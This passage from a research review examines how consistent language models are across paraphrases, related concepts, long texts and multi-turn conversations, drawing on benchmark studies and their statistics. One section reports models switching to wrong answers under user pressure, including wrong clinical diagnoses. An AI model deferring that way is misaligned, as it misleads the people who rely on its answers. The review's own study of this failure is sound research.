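| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen-3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

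Consistency improved in five of the six cases. Llama's gains were the largest, but it also lost more than five points of accuracy in mathematics, so some of its added consistency came from repeating wrong answers. Mistral became more accurate in mathematics but slightly less consistent.

Llama's gains are also hard to interpret because Choi built the test from questions that Llama had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would make it more consistent on those questions, just as students picked for one unusually bad result tend to do better next time. This problem affects Mistral and Qwen less, and their gains were modest. Training on paraphrases seems to help somewhat, but these models' answers still depend on wording.

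### A test that could decide the matter

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving current leading models four kinds of prompt: a question, the same question again, a paraphrase that people have checked, and a similar question with a different answer. They would also need to have people check a sample of the grades, and to count two different wrong answers as inconsistent.

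If the inconsistency comes from the tests, answers to the checked paraphrases should disagree no more often than answers to the repeated question. If models have trouble retrieving what they have learned, paraphrases should cause extra disagreement, mostly on rare facts, and should produce correct answers that repeating the question does not. If the text-prediction view is right, paraphrases should also cause extra disagreement, but mainly where the model gives its top two answers nearly equal probability. The question with a different answer would reveal any model that seems consistent only because it fails to respond to changes in the question.

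## Whether models apply concepts and facts without contradiction

A model can answer every paraphrase of a question the same way and still contradict itself on a related question. It might define a haiku correctly and then write one with the wrong number of syllables, or, as in the reversal curse, state that A is B but fail to state that B is A. Tests for these failures check whether answers that should differ are compatible with each other.

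### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

Their argument starts from exams. A few questions can show that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the pattern is 5, 7 and 5, will get both the definition and the poems wrong. Formally, an interpretation *f* labels every possible definition or example of a concept as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F* with the index *h* is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* for which this is true:

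$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^{*}(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^{*}$$

Keystone questions are chosen so that a person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. But a model that interprets the concept in a way no person would can answer them all correctly without understanding it. For example, it might answer that the middle line of a haiku has seven syllables and yet classify any three short lines as a haiku.

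The experiment used a definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify whether an example fitted the concept, write an example under extra constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

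The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The last two are ordinary error rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying so that guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. The classification score of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

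The results differ greatly by subject. These are the seven models' average error rates, with the doubling removed:

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory supplied about four fifths of the editing answers, so it largely determines the overall editing rate. It also had the hardest generating tasks. One was to write a game in which a player chooses the first action with a given probability at equilibrium. This takes algebra as well as the concept, because the model must find payoffs that make the opponent indifferent at exactly that probability. The psychological examples for classifying were Reddit posts labelled by a majority of three psychologists, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements about borderline cases.

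### Models that disagree with their own examples

A model that misuses a concept may have a stable but wrong idea of it, or it may apply different ideas on different occasions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether its own items were examples. The researchers call disagreement between the two steps incoherence, and they again doubled its rate to get a score. The overall score was 0.22, so the models disagreed with themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini 1.5%.

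A second, automated procedure needs no human grading after the start. The model answers a question from a standard benchmark. If the answer is correct, the model writes five new questions on the same concept, answers them, and grades its answers. For example, Claude correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered "third cousins", but marked that answer wrong. To detect models that mark every answer correct, the researchers also had each model add a subtle error to its answers and grade the altered versions.

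The score was 0.62, which corresponds to disagreement in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because a model that gives a wrong answer and then approves it counts as a success. But it is a lower bound on mistakes, which can have causes other than a missing concept. The grader may have miscounted generations, or the "subtle error" may not have been an error.

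The two measures also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 disagreed with about 30% of its own examples but had the lowest rate on the automated procedure, 18%. Gemini 2.0 disagreed with under 5% of its examples but had the highest automated rate, 43%. If both measured a general lack of conceptual understanding, their rankings should be more similar.

### The objection that these are ordinary mistakes

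*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions without understanding them, and that the study has no human baseline. The post calls the doubled scores confusing and halves all the figures, including those for generating and editing, which were never doubled. Its error rates of about 20% for those tasks are therefore too low.

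Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether people would fail the same tasks. They answer with examples of failures that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. In the best-known example, GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that does not rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't rhyme. They call this combination "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". However, hand-picked examples cannot show how often people would fail. This one can also be read as a failure to apply a concept the model has, since GPT-4o states the rule and notices the violation.

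A stricter keystone required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it were only modestly better at getting all ten further questions right. But that is a demanding standard, because a model that understands a concept and answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), however many questions it has already answered. If models had fully understood some concepts and not others, the stricter keystone should have helped more, because it would have screened out the concepts they lacked.

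### Writing and judging in newer models

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, an early comparison by Oh, Kim and colleagues, found that models were worse at judging answers to trivia questions than at answering the questions. The 2026 follow-up by Mancoridis and Hitzig tests only whether a model's answers and judgments agree. It gave ten models twelve kinds of test on 491 concepts that the models themselves had identified in benchmark questions. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then solves it. In others, it writes an answer with sound, faulty or incomplete reasoning and later judges that reasoning.

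Two of the tests closely resemble the earlier incoherence measure, and they are the nearest thing to a replication on newer models. The model writes a valid or an invalid example of a concept and then judges it. The table shows how often the judgement matched the intention, where guessing would give 50%:

| | Valid examples | Invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 87% |
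| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% |
| Mistral Large | 82% | 28% |
| All ten models | 94% | 83% |

Averaged over the two tests, the ten models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, about the same rate as the older models in 2025. The follow-up used different concepts and prompts, including prompts for examples that were not textbook cases, so the similar rates do not show a lack of progress. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in the first study, was almost perfect on several of the follow-up's tests, so a model's score depends heavily on how researchers set the task.

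Models did worst with incomplete reasoning. When asked to give a correct answer with a key step missing, they later judged the explanation incomplete only 46% of the time. They may have left out nothing important or not noticed the gap, and the test cannot distinguish between these failures.

### Consistency and clinical mistakes

The link that Mancoridis and Hitzig found between consistency and repeated medical errors rests on 49 medical concepts, such as triage and seizure. They measured how often each model repeated the known mistakes on each concept and fitted this equation:

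$$E[Y]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2C)}}$$

*Y* is the share of mistakes repeated, *A* is accuracy on medical exam questions about the same concept, and *C* is consistency between writing and judging, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimate of β₂ was 1.116. If a model with a consistency of 0.6 repeated 20% of the mistakes, the equation would predict that an equally accurate model with a consistency of 0.8 would repeat about 24%.

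The analysis used 440 model-concept pairs, but these came from at most ten models. When the researchers accounted for results from the same model being related, the p-value (the chance of a link at least this strong if none existed) rose from below 0.000001 to 0.036. Within a single model, there was no link between how consistently the model applied a concept and how often it repeated mistakes on that concept.

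With ten models, any trait that happens to differ between them could produce such a link. One candidate is a tendency to say yes. "Yes" counts as agreement in all four reasoning tests, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score, and it might also go along with a flawed clinical plan. The test of incomplete reasoning contributed most to the link, and a model is consistent on that test if it says "yes, this is incomplete". A real ability to spot gaps seems unlikely to lead to more medical omissions. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

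Models make some errors consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time it is asked the same question. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but these repeated errors did not decline in the same way.

### Orders that cannot exist

Facts can also contradict each other across questions. Suppose a model gives these three answers:

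- Canberra is west of Sydney.
- Sydney is west of Brisbane.
- Brisbane is west of Canberra.

Any two of these statements could be true together, but all three cannot. If *C*, *S* and *B* are the cities' positions from west to east, the answers require *C* < *S* < *B* < *C*, which would put Canberra west of itself. The cycle proves that at least one answer is wrong without showing which. (It is the third.)

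Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for such cycles in answers about dates and places. They drew an arrow for each answer, found an order of the items that fit most of the arrows, and counted the arrows that pointed backwards. Their score is this count divided by the number of pairs. The model compares each pair in both directions, so the share of its answers that conflict with the order is about half the score. GPT-4o scored 4.2% on 20 items from art, which corresponds to 8 conflicting answers out of 380.

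They also gave models ten relations among eleven members of a family and asked for all the others. The given relations settle every answer, so the last column below is an ordinary error rate:

| | Dates: art | Dates: ancient | US cities, east–west | Family tree, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
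| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 82.2% | 68.6% |

Most of the family errors involved in-laws or a person's sex. For example, DeepSeek-R1 labeled the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. Many of the city errors came from negative longitudes, such as when comparing −82° with −91°. These are errors in handling signed numbers, which a model can make even when its concept of "west" is correct.

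A test on invented maps shows the same thing more clearly. When the prompt gave each object's coordinates, GPT-4o compared the positions without error. When it gave only the distance and direction from each object to the next, so the model had to add up a chain of steps, GPT-4o got about 73% of the comparisons wrong. Both versions used the same concepts of east and north. On the chained version, o4-mini got every east–west comparison right and about 3% of the north–south comparisons wrong.

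Lin and colleagues suggest that full consistency may be difficult for next-token predictors because they learn relations only in the forward direction. The results for o4-mini, which is also a next-token predictor, suggest that written reasoning can overcome much of the difficulty on small problems.

Software can remove the cycles afterwards. One of the methods that Lin and colleagues tried gives each item a position *x* on a line and adds up a penalty for every answer that "*i* comes before *j*":

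$$E=\sum_{(i,j)}\max(0,\;1+x_i-x_j)$$

If the answers are consistent, the program can space out the items until the penalty is zero. For the three cities, the penalty is always at least 3, because the differences around a cycle add up to zero. The program returns the positions with the lowest penalty it can find. These always form a consistent order, but that order may be wrong. With a related method, GPT-4o's corrected answers produced a recognisable map of the United States, while Qwen2-7B's produced an almost random one.

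### Contradictions within one text

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the most cited early figure for self-contradiction, 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. The researchers had ChatGPT describe a person or thing and then, for each sentence, asked it to write another that could go in the same place. A language model judged whether the two conflicted. One description gave the computer scientist William T. Freeman's date of birth as 15 August 1955, and the alternative sentence gave the year as 1960. The alternatives never appeared in the descriptions, so the figure measures the model's uncertainty about its facts, not how often a reader would have found contradictions. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were wrong.

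To find contradictions within a text, a judge has to compare its parts. *TVIR* (2026), a project on AI-written research reports, instructs its judge to ignore whether statements are true and count only conflicts within the report. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to stories of up to about 10,000 words. Its judge, the model o4-mini, collects passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and quotes both sides of each contradiction. It also counts changes of tone and abandoned plot lines, which are faults but not strictly contradictions.

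By this count, GPT-5 made 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.52. Errors of fact and timing were the most common. The original fact typically appeared in the first third of the story, and the passage contradicting it came around the middle. In two small open models, next-token predictions were less certain in passages with errors.

These rates are hard to reconcile with later ones. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used 100 prompts from the same benchmark and counted errors in the same way, but with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It reports 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna is newer than GPT-5 and seems very unlikely to contradict itself 48 times as often. Wan and Chen used only the prompts for free-form stories, which Li and colleagues had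 found to produce the most errors, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Most of the gap is probably due to the change of judge.

The first judge found only 55% of the 1,000 inconsistencies that Li and colleagues planted in 200 stories. Correcting for the missed errors would raise GPT-5's rate only to about 0.2, so the second judge must either detect much subtler conflicts or report many that are not real. Human readers are not an easy standard either, because two professional novelists did much worse than o4-mini at finding the planted errors. The absolute rates therefore mean little, and comparisons between models are safer when the same judge has read all the stories.

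Wan and Chen found that a judge reading a whole novel reports fewer errors per page as the novel gets longer, apparently because it cannot list them all. They therefore counted only the errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, checked against all the earlier text. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote each chapter from a running summary, contradictions rose from 6.7 per 10,000 words in short stories to 9.4 in stories of 100,000 words. When it kept a structured record of characters, events and unresolved plot points, and could look up earlier chapters, the rate was 6.8 in short stories and 7.2 in the longest. Some contradictions in long texts therefore seem to arise because the model no longer has the relevant detail in its context.

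### Telling a missing concept from an unreliable skill

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (its use on a particular occasion). A model may fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The distinction is useful only if it leads to different predictions, since one could otherwise excuse any failure as poor performance.

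A model with a wrong idea of a haiku should make the same kind of mistake in poem after poem, like a person who believes the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, while a model with an unreliable skill should make scattered mistakes. Taking the majority answer from several attempts would reduce scattered mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a wrong rule. For example, if a model answers 72.5% of classification questions correctly and its errors are independent, the majority of five attempts will be right about 87% of the time.

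Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times and found that 92% of the runs gave the most common result for their test, so most of the disagreements were not random. But a skill can also fail the same way each time a hard item is repeated. A better test would use many new examples of one concept and check whether a single wrong rule predicts the errors.

Another test would be to make the task easier without explaining the concept, by removing the extra constraints, letting the model reason in writing, or giving it a program that counts syllables. If the errors disappear, the model had the concept but lacked a reliable way to apply it. GPT-4o's results on the invented maps fit this description, as does the very low incoherence of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. However, reasoning did not lower the scores on the automated potemkin procedure.

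The clinical data provide weaker evidence. A model that lacked particular medical concepts should repeat more mistakes on the concepts it applied inconsistently, but the data do not show this pattern. However, each consistency score for a model on one concept rests on about a dozen yes-or-no results, so noise could hide a real connection. People who can define the concepts should also take the same tests, with the same instructions and time to practise, to check the claim that no human would fail in this way.

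## Whether meaning holds through a long conversation

Most of the tests described so far give a model a complete question. In a conversation, people often leave out details and supply them later. The model has to combine information from several messages, and its own earlier replies become part of the text it works from. It may overlook a condition given earlier, build on an earlier mistake, or drop a correct answer because the user doubts it.

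### The same task in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of this problem. It split each of about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into short messages that together contain the same information. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, his target and the melting rate. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will probably answer 3 hours. The correct answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

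GPT-4o-mini played the user. It saw the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever piece best fitted the model's last reply. The conversation ended when the model gave a right answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, ten times per instruction, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100:

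| | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column shows how much damage the splitting itself did, for example by dropping a detail. The damage was small, since the pieces sent in one message earned 95% of the original score across all the models. When the pieces were spread over several messages, they earned an average of 61%.

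The scoring favoured the split version, because the model could try several times and a right answer at any point counted. Laban and colleagues also think real conversations would go worse, since their simulated user never misunderstood anything or gave up. But a real user might point out a mistake, while the simulated one mostly supplied the next piece.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. If *S* is the set of scores from ten runs of the same instruction, then:

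$$\text{aptitude}=P_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

*P* with the index 90 is the 90th percentile, roughly the score in a good run, and *P* with the index 10 is roughly the score in a bad one. Suppose a model's average on ten instructions falls from 90 to 60. It might now solve six of them every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, which gives 90 for both. The models' actual results were closer to the second case:

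| | Aptitude, complete → split | Unreliability, complete → split |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 → 71 | 13 → 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 → 71 | 14 → 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 → 59 | 49 → 56 |
| Average of 15 models | 76 → 65 | 24 → 50 |

Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability more than doubled. The measures are biased towards this result, though, because four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. If a model's chance of success on such an instruction fell from 100% to 60%, its aptitude would normally stay at 100 and its unreliability would jump from 0 to 100. The finding does show that most failures were on instructions that the model could sometimes solve when given them in pieces, so starting a new conversation is often worthwhile.

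Removing deliberate randomness helped much less than one might expect. With the temperature at zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 on split instructions, compared with 3 on complete ones. Rounding differences can change an early reply, and therefore the rest of the conversation.

### Newer models

The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), covers the same 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team has since tested newer models and found that the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The Decoder describes the newer loss as relative to performance when the model receives all the pieces in one message. Measured that way, the older models' loss would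 be about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested old and new models on the same six tasks. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 13.7 points, Grok 4.5's by 16.4 and GPT-4o's by 19.3. The newer models might do better in normal use, because the study capped replies at 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning.

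Results from other kinds of conversation vary. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real exchanges with patients, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though the follow-up questions may simply have been harder. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how models use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 succeeded on 76 of 100 items in all three conversation states it was tested in, while the open models were much less stable. The newest models still lose some performance as a conversation continues, but less than earlier models did.

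### Answering too early

Laban and colleagues suspect that models often answer before they have enough information and then stick to their assumptions. On the Python and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This correlation doesn't show that answering early lowers scores, because some instructions may both invite an early answer and be harder to solve.

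A better test is to train models not to answer before they have the information they need. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a training method that rewards models for right answers and for abstaining while information is missing. The method raised performance on tasks split across several messages from 62.6% to 75.1%. It also gave the models practice at solving such tasks, so abstaining may not account for the whole gain.

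### Building on earlier mistakes

Once a conversation contains a wrong answer, a model may continue from it. Viewing the model as a text predictor gives a reason to expect this, because a transcript full of mistakes is more likely than a clean one to continue with another mistake.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model keeps a running total of numbers that it looks up in the prompt. The researchers varied the number of errors in the record of its earlier answers, and found that the more errors there were, the less accurate the model was at a later step. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned in writing largely avoided it. The researchers also read failures on three benchmarks for AI agents and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of them looked similar, though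 they warn that such judgements are subjective.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, a study from November 2026, removed the model's replies altogether. Three models solved 48 of the split mathematics problems, either with the full conversation or with only the user's messages:

| | Success with its earlier replies | Success with the user's messages only |
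|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.063 | 0.354 |

The difference for Llama could be due to chance. When Mistral's context included its own replies, it tended to keep requesting more information after it had everything it needed, which is nearly the opposite of answering too early.

Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect over a wider range of tasks. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, whereas splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by an average of 18.6. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to software tools but fell by 13.3 on Python functions, presumably because the deleted drafts were useful. Among the tasks with right and wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes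 and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Filler of the same length as the original replies worked equally well on a smaller sample, so the gains did not come from shortening the text.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement raised the score. That figure overstates the benefit, because each conversation got several chances and a rerun can succeed by luck. In a control with one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply beat an ordinary rerun by 8.5 points on average. Earlier replies therefore do some harm, but a model that ignored them all would also lose the good work in them.

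### Losing information in a long text

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues placed one relevant passage at different points among many irrelevant ones and found that models answered best when it came near the beginning or end of the prompt. Laban and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the summary task, where the user supplies new documents with each message. By the eighth message, 20% of citations were to the newest documents and about 8% to those from the second or third message.

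Most of their conversations were under 8,000 tokens, however, which is short for a current model. They also tested whether repeating the information would help. After a failed conversation, the user said that the earlier answers were wrong and restated every piece in one final message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. Since the final message contained all the information, the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, most likely from the model's own replies.

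Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, labelled each of the user's earlier messages with an estimate of its relevance, which improved results for all three models they tried on all three tasks. The method also repeats the labelled messages at the final turn, so part of the benefit may come from the repetition. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every search method improved the models' answers, but each still did worse on average when the question came in pieces rather than all at once, partly because the pieces made poorer search queries.

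### Giving way to the user

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking multiple-choice questions and then repeating a short challenge up to nine times, without adding any information. On mathematics questions, "You are wrong" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41.0% to 29.1% at its lowest point, and "Are you sure?" lowered it from 41.4% to 36.4%. When the question was repeated with no challenge, accuracy varied by no more than 2.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 84.1%, but its questions were easier and a rewording followed each challenge.

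A fall in accuracy does not have to mean that the model defers to the user. He and colleagues describe the changes with two probabilities, *w* for switching from a right answer to a wrong one and *r* for switching from wrong to right. If these stay the same from turn to turn, accuracy approaches:

$$a_\infty=\frac{r}{r+w}$$

With *w* at 10% and *r* at 5%, accuracy moves towards 33%, so a model that starts at 80% will decline and one that starts at 10% will improve. GPT-4.1-nano improved slightly on a very hard exam where it began at about 10%. A model that picks a new answer at random whenever someone challenges it would show both the decline and the improvement.

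Specific suggestions from the user make it easier to distinguish deference from random switching. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. The model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. The user then suggested the other wrong options one by one and asked each time whether it would switch. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, average accuracy was 41.0% in this format, down from 57.4% when all the options were shown together. GPT-5.2 hardly changed, going from 90.5% to 89.8%.

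In another version, the model first had to reject a wrong diagnosis by choosing "none of the above". The user then suggested either another wrong diagnosis or the right one. The table shows how often models switched on the licensing questions:

| | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 92% |
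| Qwen 3 32B | 49% | 48% |
| Average of 17 models | 36% | 66% |

Guo and colleagues call it "blind switching" when a model accepts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. Only three Qwen 3 models and the two smallest models come close to this on the licensing questions. The Qwen figures look suspicious because all three models finished at about 6% on the licensing questions and 12–13% on the other two sets, whether they had to defend a right answer or "none of the above". These figures are close to the chances of a coin landing heads four times in a row (6.25%) and three times in a row (12.5%). A fault in the prompt or in how the software read the answers could produce such numbers, and deference to the user would be an odd explanation.

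Most of the other models could tell good suggestions from bad ones but accepted too many bad ones. GPT-5.2 was less steady on difficult real cases, where it switched to a wrong suggestion 20% of the time. Guo and colleagues also report that models stick with "none of the above" much less reliably than with a right answer. The size of that gap is uncertain because their table for "none of the above" uses the models' ordinary accuracy as its baseline. Still, on the licensing questions, GPT-5.2 kept "none of the above" through every suggestion only 69.5% of the time.

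### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

Şenol's second experiment used much longer conversations, each with 100 turns about a budget, a set of warehouses, a laboratory or a project schedule. For example, a model might be told that warehouse B has received 40 crates and later be asked how many the warehouse now holds. A program computed the right answer at every turn, and Şenol set the difficulty separately for each model so that later questions did not have to be harder than early ones.

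The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within twenty turns. When the models instead saw only the current message and an exact summary of the current state, written by the program, their accuracy stayed between 0.65 and 0.71 over turns 21–100. In conversations where every question was easy, accuracy was 0.82–0.86 with the summary and 0.10–0.14 without it.

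The summary shortened the text, removed the model's own replies, corrected any mistakes and added up dozens of deliveries that the model would otherwise have had to add up itself. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the collapse came from earlier errors. All three models are also small or old. Şenol tried to include a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest questions were too easy for it.

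The collapse was hard to notice from the replies themselves. Şenol tracked three scores that need no answer key: how often repeated answers agreed, how similar their reasoning was, and whether consecutive steps of the reasoning contradicted each other. For GPT-4o-mini, they changed as follows:

| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
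| Similarity of reasoning | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.54 | 0.47 |

A model that has the wrong number of crates can reason from it coherently and reach the same wrong answer again. None of the scores gave a reliable early warning across models. A single conversation also gives a monitor little evidence. In simulations of one 100-turn conversation, even a monitor that knew which answers were right could reliably detect a drop in accuracy only if it was about 50 percentage points or more.

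### Drift that levels off

Other evidence suggests that drift need not keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the next-token probabilities of three open models were from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a standard. In one task, a model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user kept asking for something more conversational. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal. The distance fluctuated but did not steadily increase. To estimate where it would settle, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

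$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

*D* is the distance at turn *t*. If *b* is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and the distance settles around −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7. Reminders also raised the ratings that an LLM judge gave all three models.

The reminders are the stronger part of this evidence. The conversations were short, with eight turns in the first task, and random noise alone can make *b* negative, because an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one. Levelling off also doesn't mean that a model is working well, since accuracy in Şenol's long conversations levelled off at about 0.1.

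### Why long tasks can still succeed

Leading models now complete work far longer than any of these conversations. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

The result comes largely from software tasks with answers that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do substantially worse when the grading covers the work as a whole. Human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the task suite it introduced in January (METR, 2026).

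Even so, a model that lost track as quickly as the models in Şenol's test could not do this. If a task took 1,000 steps and any uncorrected error ruined it, a model would need to get each step right 99.93% of the time to succeed half the time. The best models must make very few errors or repair most of the ones they make.

It probably helps that a software task usually comes with a complete description, so the model does not have to guess what the user will ask for next. The files on disk probably help in much the same way as Şenol's summary, because the model can reread the current code instead of reconstructing it from the conversation. Unlike that summary, the files may contain the model's own mistakes, but running the program can expose them. GPT-5.6 Luna also contradicted itself less often in long stories when it kept a written record of characters and events. Some long tasks also divide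 into parts that hardly affect each other. Laban and colleagues found no loss when models translated a document two sentences at a time.

None of this separates the effect of notes and tools from that of better models, since METR tested much newer systems than Şenol did. A direct test would give one leading model the same long bookkeeping task, made hard enough that it sometimes fails, and change only what it can use:

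| Condition | What better results than with the full conversation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the user's messages | The model's earlier replies were misleading it |
| The full conversation and the model's own notes | It had trouble finding or keeping track of the current state |
| Only an exact summary | Its own record was incomplete or wrong, or the conversation distracted it |
| The full conversation and a program for calculations | It made errors in arithmetic |
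| The full conversation and a check after each answer | It could recover from errors once it learned of them |

Each condition should also include a version that gives the model all the information at the start, and enough repeated runs to measure unreliability. If the model did nearly as well with the full conversation alone as with any of these aids, better models would mainly explain METR's result. If it failed without the aids, its success on long tasks would depend on having a record of the work and results it can check, which many conversations about health, money or personal plans do not provide.

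## Whether models know when they do not know

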